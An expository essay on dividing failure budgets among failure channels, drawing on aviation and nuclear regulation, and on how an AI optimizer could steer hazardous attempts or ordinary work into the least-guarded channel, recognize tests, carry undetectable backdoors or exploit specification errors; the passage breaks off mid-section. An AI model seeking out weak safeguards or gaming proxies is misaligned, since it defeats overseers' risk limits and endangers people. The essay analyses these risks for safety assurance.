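# Divided failure budgets for AI systems that seek out the weakest limit

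## How a failure budget is divided among the ways a system can fail

A failure budget is the highest total probability of catastrophe that a designer or regulator accepts for a system over a stated period, such as one flight hour or one year of operation. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where accidents are rare but severe, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems. "The whole system failing" is too broad to test or redesign, so engineers split the budget among the ways a catastrophe can happen. Each of these is a channel (engineers usually say "failure mode"), and its share is the part of the budget it may use. A team that keeps its channel within its share can then work without knowing much about the others.

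Most methods for dividing a failure budget were developed for parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. An AI system that pursues a goal might instead cause harm through whichever failure mode has the loosest limit. Whether total failures would still stay within the budget depends on what each limit assumes about the system's behaviour.

How much of its share a channel uses depends on its demand frequency and its leak rate. The demand frequency is how often, or with what probability, a hazardous situation arises in the channel during the period. The leak rate is the probability that the channel's safeguards fail when harm arises or something attempts it there. With at most one demand per period, the channel's failure probability is the product of the two.

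A hypothetical system faces exactly one hazardous demand a year. The demand falls on channel A with probability 0.90, on B with probability 0.09 and on C with probability 0.01. The operator accepts a total failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year and divides it equally among the channels.

| Channel | Demand probability | Leak rate | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
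| B | 0.09 | 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| C | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 1 | | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system passes because every channel is within its share, with C exactly at the limit, and the total is a little under the budget. But C's safeguards fail a hundred times as often per demand as A's, and C passes only because so few demands reach it.

### Why the shares add up to a limit on the whole

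In the example, each demand falls on only one channel, so the contributions add up exactly. More generally, two channels may fail in the same period, and then the sum is an upper limit on the probability that at least one channel fails. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Let N be the number of channels that fail during the period, and let p₁, …, p_K be their failure probabilities.

1. If at least one channel fails, N is at least 1, so the indicator of "some channel fails" (1 if true, 0 if not) never exceeds N.
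2. Taking averages on both sides gives P(at least one failure) ≤ E[N] = p₁ + … + p_K.

If every channel stays within its share, and the shares sum to the budget, the whole system stays within the budget. The proof does not assume that the channels fail independently, so they may fail together, in sequence, or for a common reason. When failures tend to coincide, the bound is loose because the sum counts a year once for every channel that fails in it.

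The probabilities p₁ to p_K must be the ones that hold while the system is running. If an engineer measures them under one pattern of use and the system then follows another, the inequality is still true, but the engineer has added up the wrong probabilities.

### The airliner budget

Airliner certification has used a divided failure budget for about sixty years. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on the systems of large airplanes, gives the origin of the figures. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, then certifying Concorde, put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours (10⁻⁶). It estimated that hazards in the airplane's systems caused roughly 10 percent of those accidents, so it reasoned that systems should contribute less than one in ten million (10⁻⁷).

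Showing that all the hazards together stayed below 10⁻⁷ would have meant analysing every one of them, which the authority recognized would be, in the FAA's words, "onerous and somewhat impractical". Instead, it assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and divided 10⁻⁷ equally among them, allowing each one to occur once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A failure condition is a state of the airplane caused by one or more failures or errors. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

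The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and still uses the same number. Its regulation requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. This average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the operating life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

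This arithmetic is fairly loose. The figure of a hundred conditions is an assumption, and nobody checks it against the number in a particular airplane. An airliner with two hundred conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The FAA also lets applicants treat a figure within a factor of three as "on the order of" the target, and a hundred conditions that all used this latitude would total 3 × 10⁻⁷. This looseness does not undermine the scheme, because the FAA does not treat the total as a prediction. It states that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that they serve only to evaluate "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. It keeps them because safety in service has been acceptable under these numbers and the qualitative rules together.

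Under the qualitative rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A catastrophe therefore normally takes at least two failures, and engineers reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying their probabilities. If two independent parts each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying probabilities within a channel requires the failures to be independent, unlike adding them across channels, so the FAA asks applicants to search for common causes, such as a fire, a burst tire or a shared design error, that could disable both parts at once.

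Multiplying failure probabilities is also less reliable when a failure can stay hidden. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one has already happened unnoticed, the airplane is one failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 26, 2024, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such pairs when either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight.

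### Equal, weighted and cost-minimizing shares

The British authority divided its budget twice, by different methods. It first divided by importance, giving systems a tenth of the accident total because they had caused about a tenth of the accidents. It then divided that tenth equally among the hundred conditions because it had no better basis for dividing it.

Equal division gives each of the K channels a share of B/K, where B is the budget. It needs no data beyond the number of channels. Importance-weighted division gives channel k a weight w_k and a share of B × w_k / (w₁ + … + w_K). The weights can come from past accidents, the complexity of the equipment or a panel's judgment of which channels should get larger shares.

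Cost-minimizing division starts from a curve for each channel that gives the cost of holding its failure probability to a given level, then looks for the cheapest set of shares that sum to B. At the cheapest point, a small increase in budget saves the same amount of money in every channel; otherwise, moving budget to a channel where it saves more would cut the total cost. Suppose, for example, that each tenfold cut in channel k's leak rate costs a fixed sum a_k. Holding the channel to a share b_k then costs a_k × log₁₀(d_k / b_k), where d_k is the demand frequency. The saving from a little more budget is proportional to a_k / b_k. Making that ratio equal in all channels gives b_k = B × a_k / (a₁ + … + a_K), so the channels that are more expensive to protect get larger shares.

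The three methods permit quite different safeguards when applied to the invented system. The second row uses weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the third row, a tenfold cut costs four times as much in C as in A or B.

| Division | Shares of A, B, C (× 10⁻⁴) | Leak rates permitted in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 1.1 × 10⁻³, 1 × 10⁻² |
| Weighted | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, 1.1 × 10⁻³, 5 × 10⁻³ |
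| Cost-minimizing | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻² |

With the weighted shares, channel C would fail its test because it contributes 10⁻⁴, twice its share, even though the total is still 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Keeping every channel within its share is enough to meet the budget, but not necessary. With the cost-minimizing shares, the operator would have to cut the leak rates of A and B by nearly half but could let C's safeguards fail one time in fifty.

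For hazards that arrive at random, this is sensible because it spends money where demands occur. Every figure in the right-hand column is a share divided by a demand frequency, which all three methods treat as fixed. The cost curve includes it as a constant, and weights based on past accidents already incorporate it. None of the formulas accounts for how demands would shift if the operator loosened the safeguards on C. This omission is reasonable for lightning and metal fatigue, which do not depend on how a manufacturer divides the budget, but less clearly so for a system that can choose its channel. Protecting the most exposed channel requires a different rule for dividing the budget.

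### Random and systematic failures

Fixed failure probabilities have an older problem that does not depend on a system having goals or making choices. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Hardware components fail at random, for instance when radiation upsets them, and engineers can measure the mean time between failures over many identical copies. Software does not wear out. A race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at once, is a design mistake. Khlaaf cites the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, under which a systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design or another relevant factor, such as the documentation, can remove.

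In the terms used above, a simple design fault has a leak rate of 1 on the inputs that trigger it and 0 on all others. Its apparent failure rate is therefore the frequency of those triggering inputs, which depends on how people use the system and can change even if the software stays the same.

Aviation regulators recognized this problem early and excluded software from their probability calculations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the predecessor of the current guidance, stated that its methods do not directly apply to software because nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing. The current edition addresses these errors through development assurance, a set of planned checks on requirements, design and implementation that are more rigorous where a malfunction would be more severe. It also states that numerical probabilities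 for crew and maintenance errors are not currently feasible. Its definition of an external event includes gusts, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. The 10⁻⁹ figure has therefore never covered software design errors, human mistakes or deliberate attacks, and its long service record is not evidence that a numerical budget can handle them.

Khlaaf concludes that hardware techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part breaking, are unsuitable for AI systems, because AI failures are systematic and emerge more from the behaviour of the whole system than from the breakdown of a part. The argument is convincing against borrowing component failure rates. It is weaker against measuring how often a complete AI system fails under stated conditions of use, provided those conditions don't change.

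### Guarantees and budgets for AI systems

One research programme tries to get quantitative limits for AI without relying on test records. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grant in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. They add that this inference holds only in the same operating conditions, and might no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. Testing also cannot easily rule out that a system recognizes tests and behaves differently during them.

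Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including any uncertainty about those effects. A mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest form of the resulting quantitative guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. A weaker form is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one is an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally through collective deliberation, so the size of the failure budget is a public decision in their scheme.

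A proof over every input would be attractive here because it needs no demand frequency, but it moves the uncertainty into the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a total failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ over a thousand steps, ε can be no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step. This calculation splits the budget equally over time and treats error in the world model as the only way the system can fail. In their position paper, they acknowledge that an accurate world model and a usable definition of harm are both hard to obtain for systems in open-ended settings.

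Two proposals from 2026 divide a budget for AI more literally. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that watches an AI system from outside and estimates how much risk comes from its datasets, hardware and models. The total budget is B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M), and the risk from each source must stay within its own term. When an estimate is too high, the monitor can restrict the AI system's use of that component.

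Banerjee and Raju divide expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if every catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Otherwise, a harm of size 1 that is certain to happen uses as much of the budget as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm a million times larger, so a limit on expected harm alone does not determine how likely a catastrophe may be.

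The additive split is also a convention, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. They call it an operational decomposition and do not claim that the three sources are causally independent or that an observer could distinguish their effects by behaviour alone. When a flawed dataset does damage only in combination with a particular model, the rating procedure assigns the joint effect to one source or the other. The monitor infers the three risks from the AI system's inputs and actions, and keeping all three within budget with high probability depends on well-calibrated estimates and effective interventions. The scheme is therefore closer to a method of bookkeeping and control than to the kind of bound the two-line proof establishes.

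*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses the two-line proof. The agents work in stages, first classifying network traffic and then attributing an attack to a particular variant. At each stage, a statistical method called conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Calibration on held-out examples makes the set large enough that the probability of missing the true label is at most a chosen limit. Li treats each stage as a channel and gives each of K stages a limit of α/K, so the probability of a miss anywhere in the chain is at most α. With three stages and a total of 0.10, each stage gets about 0.033. These smaller shares make the label sets larger, so the agent hands more cases to a human analyst.

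Li tested a two-stage chain with six open language models on two collections of network traffic. With a total failure budget of 0.10, the chain covered the true labels 92.7 percent of the time on average, against a target of 90 percent. One of the twelve combinations fell just short at 89.4 percent, which Li attributes to ordinary sampling noise. Average coverage exceeded the target because both stages sometimes miss on the same case. In Li's worked illustration, each stage misses 5 percent of the time, and their misses have the average correlation found in the experiments. The chain then misses about 8.3 percent of the time, below the union bound of 10 percent.

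Li points out that under the union bound alone, every division of the same total gives the same guarantee. Equal shares give a better guarantee only under a stronger condition, that each stage's probability of failure stays within its share even given that all earlier stages succeeded. The chain is then right with probability at least (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − α_K), which is largest when the shares are equal. The gain is small. For two stages and a total of 0.10, equal shares guarantee 0.9025, while a split of 0.08 and 0.02 guarantees 0.9016. Li did not check that the condition holds, and notes that shifting budget toward a harder stage could work better in practice. In the experiments, the equal split did best of the three that Li tried.

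Other caveats are more relevant to catastrophe. The guarantee limits missed labels, which may or may not lead to harm. It also holds only on average across calibration samples, so a particular deployed chain can exceed the total. And it requires live traffic that resembles the calibration data. When Li calibrated classifiers on one collection and ran them on traffic from the other, a single stage missed the true label every time in all twelve tests, including tests where its best guess was still right in as many as 78 percent of cases. The shares and the union bound had not changed, but the failure probabilities that went into them no longer held.

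## What changes when the system chooses where to fail

Li's classifiers exceeded their limits because Li ran them on different traffic. An AI system that chooses its own actions can cause a similar change itself by steering hazardous situations from one channel into another. The systems most likely to do this are optimizers, which search their possible behaviours for the one that best serves an objective.

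Suppose an optimizer now runs the hypothetical system with channels A, B and C. The safeguards still fail once in 10,000 demands on A, once in 1,000 on B and once in 100 on C. There is still one hazardous demand a year, but it is now a harmful attempt by the optimizer, which chooses the channel. If it chooses C, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻², about 33 times the budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

In general, if the attempt goes through channel k with probability q_k, and the channel's leak rate is l_k, the total failure probability is

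q_A × l_A + q_B × l_B + q_C × l_C.

This is an average of the leak rates, weighted by how often the system uses each channel. The original weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. An optimizer can choose any weights that sum to 1, so it can raise the average as high as the largest leak rate. To exceed the budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴, it only needs to steer the demand into C in just over 0.2 percent of years and keep to the original pattern in the rest.

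C has the weakest guard because few demands ordinarily reach it. If a tenfold cut in the leak rate costs the same in every channel, the cheapest division of the budget makes demand frequency times leak rate equal across the channels. C receives a ninetieth as many demands as A, so its leak rate may be ninety times as high. An optimizer can then send more demands through C than through any other channel. If C is also four times as expensive to protect, its cost-minimizing leak rate rises to 2 × 10⁻², and a single attempt steered to C uses 67 times the failure budget. Even under the weighted shares, which were strictest on C, one such attempt would use 17 times the budget.

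These multiples assume that the optimizer can choose only the channel. C's leak rate is an average over random demands, and it may come entirely from a design fault that 1 percent of inputs trigger. An optimizer that found one of those inputs would be certain to get through.

Redundant safeguards do not necessarily solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs. Two detectors that each miss one random input in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. But if each detector always gives the same response to the same input, those one in 10,000 inputs will get past both every time, and an optimizer may be able to find one of them.

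*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a "time-varying failure surface" instead of a probability built from component failure rates, because the system itself can discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes.

### Unused allowance

An engineer might call a channel's limit "loose" for either of two reasons, with opposite effects on the total. The channel may have unused allowance, the amount by which its share exceeds its present failure probability. Or it may have an unproven gap, the amount by which the worst failure probability the system could achieve exceeds the stated bound.

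An example with three channels, each with a share of 10⁻⁴, shows the effect of unused allowance alone. Each channel currently fails with probability 10⁻⁶, so the total is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers have proved that nothing the system can do would raise any channel above 10⁻⁴. An optimizer that benefits from taking more risk can then raise each channel to 10⁻⁴. If the failures do not coincide, the total rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴, a hundredfold increase that is still within the budget. Whoever set the budget agreed to this level of risk, but a forecast based on the earlier record would be far too low.

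Control engineers build systems that deliberately use up their failure allowance. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a planner for aircraft and spacecraft that takes a goal and a cap on the probability of failure from a user, then searches for the most efficient plan within that cap. The planner uses the union bound to split the cap among individual constraints, such as staying clear of an obstacle at a given moment, and chooses each constraint's share itself.

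They give the example of a racing car that must reach the finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight. A good plan therefore uses most of the allowed risk at the corner, where the car passes close to the wall, and keeps a wide margin elsewhere.

Such a planner uses nearly all of the cap. The true failure probability can equal the cap if the N constraints can only fail one at a time, but it is only 1/N of the cap if they always fail together. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle has usually not hit another. If the failures are roughly independent, they estimate that a cap of 1 percent gives a true failure probability of about 0.99 percent.

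In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) let a vehicle's controller choose its shares in the same way. They object to shares fixed in advance because the vehicle would then have the same risk limit whether an obstacle was near or far. Their controller can revise the division as the vehicle moves, as long as the shares sum to no more than the total.

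*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for systems that learn by trial and error to maximize a reward under a limit on expected cost, where cost measures unsafe behaviour. If the limit is active at the optimum, which roughly means that the system could get more reward without it, every optimal policy uses the full cost budget. The theorem gives later costs less weight, whereas a failure budget counts a catastrophe the same whenever it happens in the period, so the result carries over only by analogy. It also gives no reason to expect an optimizer to use allowance that doesn't increase its reward.

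These planners and controllers choose where to fail, yet the total risk stays within the budget because they calculate the risk of every plan they consider, rather than rely on a figure engineers measured under a different plan. The calculation depends on a model that, in both cases, gives the disturbances a normal distribution. If gusts at the racing car's corner are stronger than the model assumes, the planner will have narrowed its margin exactly where the model is wrong, and the gap it leaves at the corner will not have been proven sufficient.

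### The unproven gap

Channels A, B and C have both kinds of looseness. In the table below, the worst achievable figure for each channel is the probability of failure if the optimizer sends its one attempt through that channel and the leak rates don't change.

| Channel | Share | Present failure probability | Unused allowance | Worst achievable | Unproven gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
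| B | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| C | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻² | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |

C has no unused allowance and by far the largest unproven gap. An auditor who compared present failure probabilities with shares would conclude that C had no room to get worse. To find the gap, the auditor would need to know what would happen in C if the system behaved in ways it has not yet shown.

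Testing often cannot supply that information. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Those users were searching for failures, and they found behaviour that the evaluators had not covered. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the more extreme possibility that someone plants a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Such a model could pass every ordinary test and still fail whenever the trigger appeared.

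### When the union bound survives an optimizer

The two cases differ in the kind of bound that supports each channel's share b_k of the failure budget. Let Π be the set of behaviours open to the system over the whole period, including plans that react to events. For a behaviour π in Π, let p_k(π) be the probability that channel k fails when the system follows π. A nominal bound means that p_k(π₀) ≤ b_k for one assumed pattern of behaviour π₀. A uniform bound means that p_k(π) ≤ b_k for every π in Π.

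If every share rests on a uniform bound and the shares sum to no more than the budget, the total stays within the budget whatever the optimizer does. The total may exceed the budget if the shares rest on nominal bounds. The guarantee for uniform bounds holds because the worst total is at most the sum of the worst cases in the separate channels. Let s_k be the worst case in channel k, which is the highest value that p_k(π) can take or approach over all behaviours π in Π.

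1. Fix any behaviour π. The union bound gives P(at least one failure under π) ≤ p₁(π) + … + p_K(π).
2. By the definition of s_k, each term p_k(π) is at most s_k. The sum is therefore at most s₁ + … + s_K.
3. This last sum does not depend on π. The inequality therefore holds for every behaviour, including the worst one.

With uniform bounds, each s_k is at most b_k, so the worst total is at most b₁ + … + b_K, which is at most the budget. This holds whatever the optimizer's objective or skill, even if it knows every share and every safeguard and can arrange for failures to happen together or separately. Choosing among behaviours at random doesn't let it exceed the budget, because its failure probability is then an average of probabilities that are each within the budget.

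The negative half needs only one counterexample, and channels A, B and C provide it. All three bounds hold for the original pattern of demands, but the total failure probability under the optimizer is 33 times the budget. The union bound still holds under the optimizer, since the three failure probabilities are then 0, 0 and 10⁻².

Adding up separate worst cases can overstate the danger, because one behaviour may not be able to reach all of them. The worst cases for A, B and C sum to 1.11 × 10⁻², but an optimizer with a single attempt can reach only 10⁻². Uniform bounds on the shares are therefore sufficient but not necessary to keep the total within the budget. If the leak rate were 3 × 10⁻⁴ in every channel, a single attempt could take any channel to three times its share of 10⁻⁴, but the total could never exceed the budget. An engineer relying on this would have to show that the system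 has only one attempt.

A uniform bound also depends on what Π contains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that giving a system more options, with everything else unchanged, cannot lower the best result it can attain. By the same reasoning, more options cannot lower the worst failure probability the system can reach. A bound proved before a system gained internet access or a new software tool covers only the behaviours that were possible then. The sum also omits any channel that nobody has listed.

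The proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would be uniform bounds in this sense because they cover all inputs, but they hold relative to a model of the world. Their definition therefore requires the model to include every future effect relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, they want the model to err on the side of counting impossible effects as possible.

### Small errors on tested behaviour

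Engineers can rarely check every behaviour, so they tend to check many and hope that the rest are similar. How much this helps depends on whether an error that is small on average is also small for every behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki give a result for the case where it is. Let G_S(π) be the expected score that the designers' written specification assigns to behaviour π, and let G_H(π) be the score that π would get if the specification captured what they want. If the two scores use the same scale and differ by at most e for every behaviour open to the system, then an optimizer that maximizes G_S achieves a G_H at most 2e below the best available.

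To see why, let π_S be the behaviour with the highest specified score and π_H the one with the highest intended score.

1. The specification underrates no behaviour by more than e, so G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + e.
2. The optimizer picks the behaviour with the highest specified score, so G_S(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_S).
3. The specification overrates no behaviour by more than e, so G_S(π_S) ≤ G_H(π_S) + e.

Together, these give G_H(π_H) ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2e. The factor of two appears because the specification can be wrong about both behaviours. If e is 0.02, the best behaviour might be worth 0.90 and score 0.88, while another worth 0.86 also scores 0.88. An optimizer that chooses the worse of the two loses 0.04, which is 2e.

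Suppose the intended score is 1 minus the probability of catastrophe, and at least one available behaviour carries no risk. An error of at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ on every behaviour would then keep the optimizer within a failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The budget is no longer guaranteed if the intended score also rewards useful work, because a behaviour can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe by doing more work. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that the result does not establish safety if the intended score omits a critical constraint or represents severe outcomes badly.

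Some value of e is always available, but it may be useless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes in a related analysis that when both scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them cannot exceed 1. Setting e to 1 then guarantees only that the loss is at most 2, which is twice the length of the scale.

An average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 possible behaviours are worth 0.9 and score 0.9. The last is a disaster worth 0, but a flaw in the specification gives it a score of 1. The average error is 10⁻⁴, and a tester who tried a hundred behaviours at random would miss the flaw 99 percent of the time. A system that picked behaviours at random would almost never choose the disaster. An optimizer that searched all 10,000 would choose it every time, because it has the highest score.

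That example has one large error in a convenient place, but selection also finds small, evenly spread errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when no estimate is biased. In one of its examples, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With a thousand such options, the average would be about 3.2. A wider search therefore finds a larger error on average, even though the individual estimates are just as accurate.

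The same effect makes estimated risks too low. An operator who compares many designs and picks the one with the lowest estimated failure probability tends to pick one whose risk the estimate understates. A planner that looks for the fastest route under a risk cap tends to favour routes whose danger its model understates, because those routes appear to allow more speed within the cap. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments, which correct estimates using prior knowledge. These can reduce the average disappointment, but they do not limit the worst behaviour.

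*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme example. It starts with a mathematical description of human values and constructs a proxy, or stand-in measure, that differs from those values only in a very small region around the worst possible outcome. Optimizing the proxy is still catastrophic. The paper concedes that this construction is "not particularly natural" and expects that most natural proxies would be well aligned if they had to pass a strong enough test. The construction is therefore poor evidence about how often real specifications fail in this way, but it does show that close agreement over nearly all outcomes cannot rule out such a failure.

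### Harm as a by-product

A system can concentrate hazardous demand in the weakest channel without aiming to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the optimizer running channels A, B and C has the sole objective of finishing as many jobs as possible, and it can use any channel to do them. A's checks are thorough and take an hour, while C's take only a minute because they are lighter, which also makes C's safeguards fail more often. The optimizer moves all its work to C because the work goes faster there. Any hazardous demand from that work then arises in C too, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 10⁻², the same as if the system had been looking for a way to do damage.

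In the general mechanism that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a system favours one course of action over another when it has a higher net expected value under the system's objective. Hostility plays no part in the comparison. Extra resources or freedom from interruption can therefore be useful to a system even if its objective places no value on them in themselves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion in a formal model, where a sufficiently capable agent that pursues an imperfect proxy for what people want brings about a catastrophe. In the same model, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can use the proxy to improve on the existing state of affairs.

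There are two objections to assuming that any of these systems would seek out the weakest guard. The first, which Sienicki and Sienicki raise themselves, is that an incentive in an idealized model does not show that a trained system will recognize it or act on it. The second is that training a system with a reward does not establish that the system tries to maximize that reward once it is in use. Experiments are needed to determine whether real systems behave like optimizers in this respect.

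The other objection is that the most rewarding route may be a safe one. If thorough automation made A the fastest channel, the same job-finishing optimizer would send everything through A. The probability of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁴, roughly a third of its value under the original pattern of demands. So 10⁻² is the highest probability that steering between channels can produce with these leak rates, and an operator who knew that the objective favoured A could reasonably expect a lower one. But that expectation would be another nominal bound, since it would hold only while A remained the fastest channel.

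## Whether a deliberate adversary can be given probabilities

An operator who expects an optimizer to prefer channel A is assigning probabilities to its choices. Regulators and security analysts have long disagreed about whether anyone can do this for human attackers, who also look for weak points. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants in 1986, it left out sabotage because it saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk".

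The goals limit the risk from reactor accidents alone. An average person living near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths in the surrounding population. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor accident may add at most a one in two million chance of prompt death each year.

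The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, shows that the Commission had also excluded sabotage from a trial version of the goals in 1983. The Commission said it intended to do everything necessary to keep such risks very low. In 1985 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported a rule that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of a numerical objective. Sabotage never received such a share, so a plant could meet the safety goals and still be easy to attack.

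A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged the exclusion in court, arguing that the NRC should have considered the risk of sabotage separately when it licensed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. In 1989, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the group on this point. According to ELR's summary of *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court accepted that the risk assessment techniques of the time gave no meaningful basis for measuring sabotage. The group won on a different claim, about design changes to limit the damage from severe accidents. The court ordered the NRC to consider those changes because the agency had not found the risk of such accidents to be remote and speculative.

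### A specified attacker instead of a probability

The NRC deals with sabotage by describing an attacker and requiring each plant's physical protection to defend against that attacker "with high assurance". It calls the description a design-basis threat and has had one in its regulations since 1979.

The federal regulation *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the eCFR's online text as of July 2026, describes attackers who have military training, are willing to die and know which equipment to hit. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and active help from an insider. They may attack as one group through one entry point, or as several groups or individuals through different ones. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks.

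The regulation assigns no probability to any entry point. A plant cannot justify a weak gate by arguing that intruders rarely try it, because the attackers the regulation describes know the site and can choose the gate. The plant therefore has to show something close to a uniform bound over every attack that fits that description.

Like any uniform bound, the regulation's description of the threat covers only the attacks it includes. World Nuclear News, in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, reported that a revised description covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. Evidence that a plant can defeat every attacker in the regulation is therefore not evidence that it could survive an attack from an aircraft.

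"High assurance" also has no numerical value. Analysts on an NRC study tried to express the benefit of measures against sabotage and tampering as a reduction in the frequency of core melts, but they did not use design-basis threat assessments "because of their lack of frequency information". Nobody can add such an assessment to accident probabilities and compare the sum with a failure budget.

US aviation rules also treat deliberate acts separately. The FAA's 10⁻⁹ standard for airliner systems excludes sabotage, and other rules set security requirements for the design of large airliners. For example, the cockpit door must resist forced entry, and the airplane must have a designated place for a suspected bomb where an explosion would do the least damage to critical structures and systems. A manufacturer does not have to estimate how often hijackings or bombings occur.

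Nuclear regulation is becoming less strict about separating accidents from attacks. In March 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, writes that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, is central to security planning under these rules. The security requirements in Part 53, as published in the eCFR, still refer to the design-basis threat.

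The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would go further by replacing many detailed security requirements with performance-based criteria informed by risk. It responds to a 2025 executive order that told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on "credible risks". The NRC estimates that its proposals, which also cover drug testing and fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The NRC (2026) said the changes would maintain strong security protections. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that they would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences.

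Deciding which threats are credible usually involves judging how likely they are. A regulator that uses a design-basis threat makes that judgment once, when it decides which attackers to include. After that, a plant cannot dismiss a listed attack as improbable.

### Attack probabilities as ordinary judgments

US counter-terrorism analysts went the other way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security worked with national laboratories to assess the risk of terrorism, and the laboratories proposed the probabilistic methods that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. The usual formula multiplies three factors:

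risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs × consequences of success.

The first two factors correspond to a channel's demand frequency and leak rate.

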